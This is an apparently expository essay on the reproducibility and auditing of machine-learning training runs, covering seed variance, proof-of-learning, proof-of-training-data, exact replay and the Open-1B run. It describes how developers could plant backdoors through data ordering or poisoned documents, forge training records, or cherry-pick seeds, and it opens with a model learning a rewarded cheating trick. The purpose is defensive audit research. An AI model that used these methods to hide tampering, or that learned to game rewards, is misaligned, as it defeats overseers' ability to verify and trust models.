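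Safety depends partly on rare behaviour, and chance can affect whether a model learns it. A grader can reward a trick only if the model happens to try it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model tries a particular way of cheating in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and a run samples 5,000 answers on tasks where it would work. The chance that the trick never appears is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%. In roughly four runs in ten, the model would try it at least once and might learn from the reward. Those runs could have the same average reward as the others for most of their training, so the average would not show the difference.

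With 100,000 answers, the trick would turn up in almost every run. The runs would then be more alike, but only because the model could learn to cheat in nearly all of them.

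## What randomness does to an audit

An auditor who repeats a training run and gets a different model has to work out why. A new seed or different rounding could have caused the difference, but so could a change that the developer left out of the record. How much difference an auditor can accept depends on the claim they are checking.

### Three degrees of reproducibility

*Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the literature, found that researchers writing about reproducibility use the same term for different ideas and different terms for the same idea. For an audit, it helps to separate three degrees of reproducibility: a rerun can produce the same bits, a set of reruns can produce the same distribution of properties, or an independent study can reach the same conclusion.

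Suppose a developer claims that models trained with its new recipe refuse 98% of dangerous requests, compared with 90% for its old recipe.

| Degree | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bits | A rerun gives exactly the published weights | The recorded data, code, settings and seeds are enough to produce this model | Whether other seeds would give a similar model |
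| Same distribution | Twenty runs with new seeds refuse between 97.2% and 98.9% | The recipe reliably gives models like this | Whether the released model came from this recipe without changes |
| Same conclusion | Another team, with its own data and tests, finds that the new recipe leads to more refusals | The advantage doesn't depend on the developer's data or tests | The exact figures, and how the released model was made |

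Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, makes a similar division for scientific experiments. An experiment is outcome reproducible if a repeat gives the same outcome. For an image classifier, according to *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), this means that every image gets the same label. Two models with different weights could achieve this. An experiment is analysis reproducible if the labels differ but the same analysis, such as a comparison of error rates, leads to the same conclusion. It is interpretation reproducible if the analysis differs too but the conclusion still holds.

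Gundersen sees little value in running the same program on the same hardware, because the only thing that changes is who runs it. An experiment repeated with different code and data supports a more general conclusion. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) likewise describes exact repetition as only a small part of what reproducibility should mean.

Rerunning the training is more useful to an auditor than to a scientist, because the auditor wants to know whether the training record is true. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) argues that if training is deterministic, a check will expose any false information a developer gives about the data or the method. This holds only if the auditor can trust the starting weights. Otherwise, a developer could present the finished weights as the random starting weights of a run that barely changed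 them, and the rerun would match.

### Auditing a model and auditing its recipe

An audit usually tests one model. If the same training recipe can produce models with different traits, a good result for one of them doesn't show that the recipe is safe. The argument depends on how much the models differ in ways that matter, since small differences in test scores would hardly affect an auditor's judgement.

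Changing only the random seed can make a large difference to the trained model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition and then had to generalise to longer problems. At many model sizes, runs that differed only in their seeds fell into two clusters, one that generalised well and one that did poorly, so hardly any runs scored close to the average for their size.

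Seeds can also affect safety findings, such as those on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for this in 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights, using several seeds. Only two models showed the effect consistently. An auditor who fine-tuned each model once could have got a different count.

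If a trait appears in 5% of runs, a single rerun will miss it 95% of the time. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, so for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

or 59 runs. This assumes that the tests always recognise the trait. If they recognise it only half the time, the number rises to 119. At the $2.75 million estimated earlier for one run of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, 59 runs would cost about $162 million. Ten runs without the trait would be much cheaper, but they can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as a quarter of all runs have it.

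Repeating only the last stages of training, such as fine-tuning, takes fewer resources than repeating all of it. But an audit that did this would miss differences that come from the pretraining seed, such as some of those between the BERT models.

Whether an audit must cover the recipe depends on how people will use the result. A hospital that installs one fixed version of a model needs evidence about that version, but a developer that retrains every month and uses January's audit to justify the June release needs evidence about the recipe. So does a researcher who claims that a training method prevents deception.

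A developer whose model has a dangerous trait may correctly say that 95% of training runs would not have produced it. That is a reason to train again with the same recipe, but it is not a defence of the model the developer released.

### Room for unrecorded changes

Rerunning training honestly on different hardware usually produces slightly different weights, so an auditor who compares weights has to allow some tolerance. A dishonest developer who knows the tolerance can make a change that stays within it. This is a serious problem only if such a small change can do harm.

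Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a typical comparison. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and calculates

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

Here W_{i−1} is the first checkpoint, W_i is the developer's next checkpoint and Ŵ_i is the auditor's version of it. The double bars denote distance, so the formula divides the gap between the two results by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. If the weights moved 10 units in both runs and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. An auditor who accepts errors of up to 3% will pass this result, but could also pass a deliberate change of similar size.

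Choi and colleagues tested this on a language model with 124 million weights, whose training they had divided into 18 stretches. In one stretch they secretly added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a collection of computer code. Repeating the stretch exposed the addition in both cases. But they state that their method misses small additions of data, so it can't yet detect an inserted backdoor or the use of a copyrighted work. It also misses small edits to the weights.

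The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Adding 5% to one of 18 stretches adds about 0.28% to the whole run. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest models with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of the training text, less than a thousandth of the 0.28%.

One remedy is to remove the honest differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) do each calculation with more digits than the model needs and then round the result. This usually erases any disagreement between two machines, except when a value falls close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers. When rounding to whole numbers, for instance, a machine that gets 2.4999 rounds to 2, and one that gets 2.5001 rounds to 3. The developer's machine therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor's machine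 rounds the same way. The method gave identical weights across three types of Nvidia GPU, for networks with 23 million and 117 million weights. The auditor can then set the tolerance to zero, because no honest differences remain.

The other remedy is to measure the differences between honest machines more carefully. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, because operations such as clipping can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also looks at the whole spread of differences instead of a single total. Suppose a gradient has 10,000 entries and honest machines differ by 0.001 on each, a total Euclidean distance of 0.1. If a developer shifts one entry by 0.05, the total rises by only 12%, but that entry is off by 50 times the usual amount.

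Su and colleagues set their limits by running the declared procedure honestly on different devices. With the training settings unchanged, they wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. When they reused the limits with other datasets, settings and GPUs, the rate was at most 1.1%. They then simulated an attacker who knew the limits and tried to alter particular predictions while staying within them. The attacker never succeeded against their method, but beat each of three earlier methods in at least one setting, including Choi and colleagues' Proof-of-Training-Data. These results are encouraging but not a proof. Su and colleagues do not aim to catch every deviation, and they leave out attacks on the optimizer state.

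Random variation in test scores can also hide tampering. If reruns of the same training vary by half a point, a developer who secretly dropped part of the safety training and lost 0.2 points can attribute the gap to noise. A pattern of such gaps across several models is harder to deny. Noise alone should favour the developer about half the time, so the probability that the developer's published score beats the auditor's rerun for at least nine of ten models by chance is about 1%. If this happens, the developer may have tampered with the runs or published the best of several, and in either case the auditor has grounds to ask for the missing records.

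### Malicious choices that look random

A developer who chooses the random numbers used in training controls part of the outcome. The choice may leave nothing suspicious in the record, since an honest generator could have produced almost any sequence. Exact reproduction gives no protection, because rerunning training with a maliciously chosen seed produces the same malicious result.

The order of the data is one such choice. Take the small model from the first section, which sees example A (x = 1) and then example B (x = 2). After the two updates, its weights are

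$$\theta_{\text{end}} = \theta_{\text{start}} - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A$$

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two examples at the starting weights, and H_B describes how B's gradient changes as the weights change. Without the last term, the weights would end at w = 1.8 and b = 0.6 in either order. The last term subtracts 0.24 from w and 0.12 from b, giving 1.56 and 0.48. In the opposite order, the term becomes η²H_A g_B and subtracts 0.06 from each, giving 1.74 and 0.54. With a small learning rate, one swap has little effect, and over many random batches the effects partly cancel, but an attacker can choose an order in which they add up.

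Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, made small classifiers less accurate by changing only the order of their training data. An image classifier that normally reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 26% and 31% when they sorted the images by how difficult they were for the model. Reordering only whole batches lowered it to about 79%, and made almost no difference on a set of news articles.

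They also planted backdoors using unaltered images. An update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, so a batch of unaltered images can push the weights in nearly the same direction as a batch of poisoned ones. In the best case, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of images with the trigger, compared with over 99% when the training images themselves contained it. A less conspicuous trigger worked on at most 34% of images, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

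For the backdoors, the attacker could repeat some images and leave others out, so an auditor with a log of the data order might notice. The models were also small and went through the same data many times. A large language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so the results may not carry over. But the attack doesn't require control of the whole project. Shumailov and colleagues point out that someone could place it in the storage system or the data-loading software.

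A simpler method is to try many seeds and keep a favourable one. If a trait appears in 5% of runs, a developer who wants it will need 20 attempts on average, and can then truthfully record the seed that produced it. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues, 2023) found that the order of the data was the main source of variation in how accurate models were for different groups of people. Changing the order for a single pass through the data could control a group's accuracy, with a negligible effect on overall performance. A developer could use this to favour a group or pass a fairness test.

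Checking that numbers look random is a weak defence against tampering. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on a technique that adds random noise to inputs to measure how certain a prediction is. The attackers altered the random number generator, and it still passed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard tests at their default settings. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must be able to show where their random numbers came from.

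One way is to commit to the seed in advance. Choi and colleagues derive it from the data:

$$s = H\bigl(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\bigr)$$

The developer computes the seed by hashing each training example, joining the resulting codes end to end, and hashing the result. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example changes the seed and therefore the entire order, so a developer can't design examples to fit a particular order.

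The last ingredient, s_rand, is a 32-bit number that the developer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. This leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds. Suppose a developer wants eight particular documents to appear in the last tenth of training. A random order does this about once in 100 million tries, so roughly 43 of the seeds would work, and the developer could search for one without training any models.

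To close this gap, someone other than the developer has to supply the random seed after the developer has fixed everything else. Some designs already include the commitments this requires. For each run, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes codes that fix the dataset and starting weights, and a public seed for sampling the data. A developer who dislikes the result could still ask for another seed, so the record has to list every seed issued. Choi and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model generates it.

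### When chance decides individual cases

Two classifiers that each make yes-or-no decisions with 95% accuracy disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens for

$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

of people, or 950 out of 10,000 loan applicants. If the classifiers share most of their errors, the figure is lower. With 4% of people misjudged by both, they disagree on only 2%. Either way, some applicants get a loan or a refusal according to which classifier the bank happened to train.

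Models with equivalent accuracy on a task can differ in their internals. This is usually called model multiplicity, a definition *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) takes from a 2022 paper by Black, Raghavan and Barocas. When such models also give different answers, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often randomness affects individuals. They trained 100 simple models on COMPAS, a dataset used in research on predicting whether defendants will reoffend. All 100 gave the same prediction for one person but split evenly on another. A court using any one of these models would get a definite answer about the second person, with no sign that half of the models predicted the opposite.

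Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models from the same learning process agree about a person:

$$\mathrm{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes". If 100 models split 90 to 10, self-consistency is about 0.82. An even split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible value. With 101 models of a more complex type, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, which means their prediction was little better than a coin toss.

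These models differed because Cooper and colleagues trained each one on a different random sample of the data, so the results don't measure the effect of seeds. Seeds might hardly matter for the simplest models, as with Summers and Dinneen's linear classifier. An auditor needs to know whether an outcome depended on the seed or on which past cases the developer happened to collect, though the person affected may not care. Repeating the run with the same data would reveal only the effect of the seed.

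Cooper and colleagues propose taking a vote among many models and giving no prediction when self-consistency is too low. A threshold of 0.75 requires at least about 85% of the models to agree. On an income dataset, the error rate fell from 17% to 8% for the people who still got a prediction. It would have been close to 40% for those set aside, so predictions for them would have been of little use. On COMPAS, however, the simple version would set aside almost half of all cases, which would have to be decided another way. A version that first averaged the models in groups set aside fewer people but made more errors.

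Multiplicity also lets developers choose among models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when many models are equally accurate, a company can almost always find one that disadvantages a protected group less than its current model does. The company can then no longer claim that accuracy required the disparity. But choosing a model for its fairness brings back the problem of selection. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites a warning that fairness gains on the training data may not carry over to new people, and that companies required to report such gains could manipulate them, a practice some researchers call "D-hacking".

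*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) finds that existing disclosure rules can't fully prevent a company from cherry-picking among equally good models, and that AI coding agents might do so inadvertently. For a one-off analysis, it recommends registering in advance the range of models to be searched. For models in continuous use, it recommends tracking versions. If an applicant rejected in March complains in June, for example, auditors need to examine the version that rejected them.

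Choosing by chance can be fair. If a firm has ten places and twenty equally qualified applicants, a lottery is reasonable, as long as no interested party controls it. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that deliberate randomness can also keep a person from getting the same outcome from every decision-maker. Suppose half of all possible models would accept a certain applicant. If ten employers share one model, the applicant has a 50% chance of rejection by all ten. If each employer trains its own and the results are independent, that chance is about 1 in 1,000. The stronger complaint about randomness in a classifier is that rejected applicants are told they fell short, whereas in a lottery they would know that chance decided.

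### Exact reproduction or a range

Developers can reasonably object that much of this concerns models that nobody uses. A released model is one fixed set of weights, and an auditor can test it regardless of how it was trained. If it handles a hospital's cases correctly, it doesn't matter to the patients that other seeds would have produced a worse model. The objection is sound for faults that tests can find. It is much weaker for backdoors, which tests can miss, and it doesn't justify rejecting an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted.

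Training also benefits from randomness in the starting weights and in the choice of batches, since randomly drawn batches give the right gradient on average. An auditor can learn what a training recipe usually does by running it with twenty different seeds, but not by repeating one deterministic run twenty times, which produces the same model each time.

The range of scores from such reruns can also help check the released model. If the model came from the same recipe and nobody selected it for its score, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among all the runs. With n reruns, the chance that it falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1), ignoring ties. For 19 reruns that is 10%, including a 5% chance of beating them all. If the released model does beat them all, an auditor has reason to ask how many candidates the developer tried.

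A range is enough when the auditor wants to know whether a recipe is reliable, or whether the developer skipped a large part of the training or used very different data. Exact reproduction is worth the effort when a tiny unrecorded change could do serious harm, as with a backdoor in a model that controls important systems. It is also better when the auditor and the developer are likely to dispute the result, because the developer can't explain away even a small difference in weights as randomness if the procedure should give identical bits.

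An auditor of a large language model may be unable to afford a full exact rerun or dozens of training runs with new seeds. A cheaper plan is to replay short stretches of the original run to check the record, and to repeat only the fine-tuning with several seeds to see how much the model's behaviour varies.

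## Checking that a training record is true

Before an auditor replays any part of a training run, the developer has to commit to one version of the record. Otherwise the developer could wait to hear which part the auditor has chosen and then invent data to fit it.

A developer can commit to a training record with little extra work by publishing a signed log. The developer calculates a hash of every batch and checkpoint, signs the list of hashes with a secret key and publishes it with a date. The data can stay private until an auditor asks for them. Anyone who later receives a file can check that it matches its hash and that the list came from this developer. The signature proves who made the log and the date proves that it existed by then, but neither proves that the log is true, because a developer can also sign a false one. The auditor therefore still needs a way to test the log against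 the model.

### Replaying the largest updates

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a test for a different kind of dispute, in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it. Only the real owner has the checkpoints saved during training, the list of batches used between them, and the settings, which together make up a proof-of-learning. The owner encrypts this proof so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes the result.

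The verifier then does three things:

1. Test whether the starting weights in each layer look like draws from the random distribution that the owner declared. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and pick out the few largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. Replay those stretches, and accept the proof if each result lands within a set distance of the published checkpoint.

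The verifier has to allow some distance between the recorded and recomputed weights because rounding differs between machines. To find out how much, Jia and colleagues trained two small image classifiers for 200 passes through their data. They compared each difference with the distance between two networks trained independently, with different starting weights and batches. When they replayed single updates of the smaller classifier, the results were about 0.1% of that distance from the originals. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, the final models were about 96% of that distance apart. A verifier who tolerates rounding differences therefore has to compare short stretches of training.

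The method needs little extra storage, because one checkpoint per pass was enough and many developers already save that many. But it can reveal much of the training data to the verifier. A verifier who replays 1% of every pass would be expected to see 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of the training examples after 200 passes. For a language model trained on its text only once, the same check would reveal 1%.

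### Forged proofs

Jia and colleagues argued that a thief would have to work backwards from the final weights to a plausible random start, which would take at least as much computation as training. Other researchers soon found shortcuts, and Choi and colleagues describe two of them.

One way to forge a record is to choose convenient initial weights. The test in step 1 checks the values in each layer but not their positions. A forger can therefore draw random numbers properly and then put the largest ones where the stolen model has its largest weights, without changing the test's result.

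The other is to make up data that push the weights in the desired direction. The two-weight model from the first section shows how easy this can be. Its first batch had two examples, (x = 1, y = 5) and (x = 2, y = 4), and the update changed the weights from w = 1 and b = 0 to w = 1.4 and b = 0.3. A batch with the single example (x = 4/3, y = 13/3) gives exactly the same update. The model predicts 4/3, so the error is −3 and the gradient is (−4, −3), the same as for the original batch. An auditor who replays this update will find a perfect match with either batch.

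*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses the term "forgeability" to mean that someone can replace training examples with others and keep the updates almost identical. Forgery is even easier if the check allows checkpoints to differ by up to a set distance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces a long list of weights to one number, so many different checkpoints can fall within the limit.

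Checking only the largest weight changes is also risky, because a forger who knows the rule can spread a faked segment of training over many small changes. An auditor can avoid this by choosing some segments at random after the developer has published the log.

Proof-of-learning may not catch a developer who falsifies its own training record, because it is meant to stop a thief who wants to spend less than the cost of training. The developer has already trained the model and may be willing to spend more to hide something. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed scaling proof-of-learning and making it resistant to attack as unsolved problems. It also described an alternative, in which a verifier with little computing power questions the trainer to establish that a model's loss is close to the lowest possible. This would check the model's quality, but a poisoned model with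 a low loss could pass.

### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

Choi and colleagues take on the harder task of catching a dishonest developer who has plenty of computing power. In their proof-of-training-data protocol, the developer gives the auditor the data, code and checkpoints, and derives the seed from the data using the formula in the previous section. Deriving the seed this way blocks both shortcuts, because the forger can't choose the starting weights or the order of the examples.

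Replaying the whole run would still be too expensive. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. They therefore added a cheaper test, based on the fact that a model fits a text unusually well just after training on it. They measure this with

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

Here L(d, W) is the loss of checkpoint W on document d, and the other term is the average loss on documents kept out of training. Suppose the held-out average is 3.00 at one checkpoint and 2.98 at the next, while the loss on d falls from 3.01 to 2.88. M then rises from −0.01 to 0.10, which suggests that the model was trained on d between the two checkpoints. One document proves little because some texts are easier than others. But the average of M over many documents peaked clearly at the right checkpoint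 in a 124-million-weight model and in three Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights.

The auditor can use the same measurements to limit how much declared data the developer could have skipped. The auditor first finds the change in M that 90% of held-out documents exceed. Any declared documents the developer skipped should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below that value. If only 2% of all the declared documents fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of them. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run.

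These tests exposed two known forgeries. In one, the forger joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, so the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data. In the other, the forger hides the join by inserting averages of two real checkpoints. These averages pass a check of the loss curve, but they lack the usual peak in memorization of the data that supposedly produced them.

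Memory tests can't reveal undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. Replaying a stretch of training can reveal it if the addition is large enough to exceed the tolerance. A developer might hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. Choi and colleagues mention this possible attack but did not test it.

### Traces of training order in the final weights

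A model's memory of a document peaks after the model trains on it, then gradually fades. The final weights should therefore fit late documents slightly better than early ones, so an auditor can test the declared order of the training data without intermediate checkpoints. The auditor measures the final model's loss on a sample of documents and calculates how strongly it correlates with their declared position in the run.

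If the developer drew the order at random, a document's position is unrelated to its difficulty, so a model trained in a different order should show a correlation near zero. In a sample of 40,000 documents, that correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.005. A correlation of 0.02 would be four standard deviations from zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

A positive result would be good evidence that the declared documents, in roughly the declared order, shaped these weights. It wouldn't rule out other influences, because 250 poisoned documents, for example, would hardly affect the correlation. The trace may also be faint. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation became stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Fine-tuning on other text could weaken the trace further. The method suits an auditor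 who has only the final weights and the data order, and who suspects that the record describes a different run.

### Exact replay and disputes

An auditor doesn't need a tolerance if both machines produce the same bits, as they do when they share rounding decisions using Srivastava and colleagues' method, described in the previous section. Logging these decisions made training take 20 to 40% longer, and using the log made the audit take 30 to 70% longer.

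The log is large compared with the amount of text. Fine-tuning a model with 117 million weights on batches of 512 tokens produced at least 18 megabytes of log per update. If the log grows in proportion to the text, 400 billion tokens would require about 14 petabytes. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions per update, so a better way of predicting the close cases could make the log much smaller. A dishonest developer could also choose among those few decisions to get a slightly different model. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave the question open.

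If training can be replayed exactly, a judge can settle a dispute about the record without repeating the whole run. The developer hashes each checkpoint, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, called the root, covers the whole run. An auditor who repeats the training builds the same tree. If the roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the two sides compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and repeat until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. The judge then replays only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to see who is wrong. A developer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit, and an auditor who raises a false alarm can be penalised.

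The judge does little work, but someone must first repeat the whole training run. The method also works only if at least one auditor is honest and the developer shares its weights and data with them.

*Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach, known as refereed delegation, to machine learning. A client gives the same job to several companies it doesn't trust, and a referee resolves any disagreement, so the client gets the right answer if at least one company is honest. Because each update is a sequence of operations, the two sides can keep comparing intermediate results within an update until they narrow the disagreement to one matrix multiplication.

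### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets anyone check a training record without repeating the run or seeing the data. The developer publishes hashes of the data and the weights, together with a proof that the declared procedure produces those weights from that data. The proof reveals nothing else, but producing it is slow. Srivastava and colleagues report that a 2024 system took 22 minutes per update for an image network with 10 million weights and batches of 16 pictures, compared with 6 seconds for training and auditing by their own method. At 22 minutes each, 80,000 updates would take more than three years, and language models are far larger. These systems also replace some of the network's functions with approximations that are easier to prove, which can make the model worse.

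Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran, using a key stored in the chip. The developer publishes the signed statements, and the auditor checks the signatures and checks that the program and data match their declared hashes. This slows training somewhat. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of every chip, because an attacker who extracts the key from a single GPU can sign false statements. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients then lose all the guarantees.

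Even a perfect proof or signature would cover only the declared procedure and data, so these methods share that limit with exact replay.

### Open-1B

*OPEN-1B* describes the most complete attempt so far at a training run that outsiders can replay exactly. Its developer, Gensyn, is building a network for machine learning on computers whose owners don't know or trust each other, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such work can be verified.

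The model has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs for 27.8 days. It released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program for replaying any step. The program runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors, and should produce the same bits on all of them.

Most of the work went into fixing the order of sums, since rounding makes the result of a sum depend on its order. During training, each of six machines calculated a gradient from its share of the batch, and the cluster added the six gradients in pairs, as follows:

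$$\bigl((g_1 + g_2) + (g_3 + g_4)\bigr) + (g_5 + g_6)$$

An auditor with one device calculates the gradients one after another and adds them in the same grouping as the original run, storing only a few partial sums at a time. Within each machine, the program adds the eight GPUs' contributions in order of GPU number, from lowest to highest. CPUs and Nvidia GPUs can round a division differently, so both the cluster and the replay program compute averages by multiplying by a reciprocal calculated in advance.

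Where devices differ in what they can do, Gensyn made every device behave like the most limited one. For example, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the other devices do too.

Gensyn uses a counter-based random number generator, which calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Any device can therefore produce any part of the sequence and get the same values. A conventional generator calculates each number from its current internal state, so the result depends on how many numbers it has already produced and how the work was divided. The run used no dropout, so it needed random numbers only for the starting weights and the data order.

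The data order doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. Seeded generators choose which source supplies the next document, the order of the files in each source and the order of the documents in each file. The program joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With 48 GPUs, each GPU takes every 48th window. Changing the number of GPUs would change which GPU gets each window, but not the windows' content or numbering.

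After every step, the program hashed the batch, the gradients, the weights and the optimizer state, so an auditor who replays a stretch can find the exact step at which the results diverge. Gensyn completed the run in seven segments because of engineering problems, restarting each time from a checkpoint. The program also skipped five steps whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened at steps 1,782 and 43,737. This rule is part of the code, so a replay skips the same steps.

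### The price of identical bits

Gensyn compared its software with an optimised version of the same model in PyTorch, a standard program for training neural networks. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second, from which the slowdowns with hashing can be calculated.

| Machines (8 GPUs each) | PyTorch | Open-1B without hashing | Slowdown | Open-1B with hashing | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
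| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 | 40,000 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 | 74,900 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 | 132,700 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 | 169,400 | 6.7 |

Without hashing, Open-1B's software was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than PyTorch. Gensyn's actual run hashed every step on six machines, so its slowdown was closer to 6.7 times. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, and the company expects to eliminate most of that time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs.

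The choice of number format hides part of the drawback of reproducible training. Gensyn did most of the calculations with 8-bit integers because its reproducible software was even slower with the usual 16-bit numbers, 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The 8-bit model ended with a loss about 0.2 higher than the 16-bit PyTorch version, which means it typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability.

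Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, scores 31.9 after pretraining. Most of that gap may come from the amount of training text rather than from exact arithmetic, since OLMo 2 1B learned from ten times as much. But slow software is one reason Gensyn trained Open-1B on only 400 billion tokens.

### How much of the run to replay

Checkpoints every 100 steps divide the run into 810 segments, the last one shorter. If a developer secretly adds poisoned documents in one segment and publishes the real checkpoints with a false list of data, replaying that segment from the list will produce weights that don't match the checkpoint at its end. Every later segment will replay correctly because it starts from a published checkpoint that already contains the effect of the poison. An auditor who doesn't replay the false segment will find nothing wrong.

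If f segments are false and the auditor replays m at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{810 - f}{m} \Big/ \binom{810}{m}$$

Replaying 81 segments, a tenth of the run, gives a 10% chance of catching a single false segment. If ten segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 65%. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs to replay 209 segments if ten are false and 770 if only one is.

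Sampling therefore works well against widespread cheating, such as skipping a quarter of the data, but badly against a small, concentrated change. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to poison their largest models would fill less than a tenth of a typical Open-1B step of 4.7 million tokens. The poisoning might fade more if the documents were used all at once than if they were spread over the run, but a developer could at least attempt the whole attack within one segment.

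Gensyn's answer is to share the work among many volunteers. If they choose segments independently and at random, any particular segment still has a 29% chance of being unchecked after 1,000 replays, and covering all 810 would take about 5,900 replays on average. A public list of segments that still need checking would reduce this to 810, provided that someone honest checks each one. A false report of success could leave a segment unchecked, so it would be sensible to require at least two reports from unconnected people. A false report of failure does little harm because others can replay the segment. *OPEN-1B* describes the scheme but gives no results from it.

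A full audit is affordable for a model this small. On one machine, Open-1B's software processed about 5,300 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, a single H100 would replay an average segment in about 26 hours. Replaying all 810 segments would take about 21,000 GPU-hours and cost about $42,000 at the rate of $2 per GPU-hour used earlier for Olmo 3. A consumer GPU or a laptop would take much longer.

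### What an exact replay proves

*OPEN-1B* claims that bitwise verification "guarantees that the model was trained exactly as declared". This is largely justified if honest auditors replay every segment, starting from the seed, and every hash matches. The declared data, code and seed then produce exactly these weights. No undeclared document can have changed them, because even a slight change to a gradient would almost certainly alter the hashes.

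Forging a training record for Open-1B would be much harder than forging a batch for the two-weight model, where the forger could invent an example to fit one update. The forger would have to find 400 billion tokens of mostly public text that, in an order fixed by a seed, gave the same bits as a different dataset. Nobody knows a practical way to do this, so such a forgery is not a realistic objection here. The auditor also recalculates the starting weights from the seed, which makes the check of those weights much stronger than in proof-of-learning.

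Until auditors have covered the whole run, however, the guarantee is only a probability. Auditors also depend on Gensyn for part of the check. The company released its training code but describes RepOps, the library that does the arithmetic, as proprietary. An auditor who replays a step with the same library will reproduce any fault in it. In an earlier Gensyn run, an error in the library's attention code set some of the gradients to zero, and the team noticed only because the gradient norm rose slowly after about 116 billion tokens. A replay of that run would have matched. The check would be much more convincing if an independent team wrote its own version of the arithmetic and got the same hashes.

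"As declared" also leaves out several things that can matter as much as undeclared data:

- Poison in the declared data. The training mix contains 332 million documents, and a replay treats a poisoned one like any other. *OPEN-1B* says that an audit lets people be certain which biases may be present, but that is true only in the sense that they have the text. They would still have to find the problem in it.
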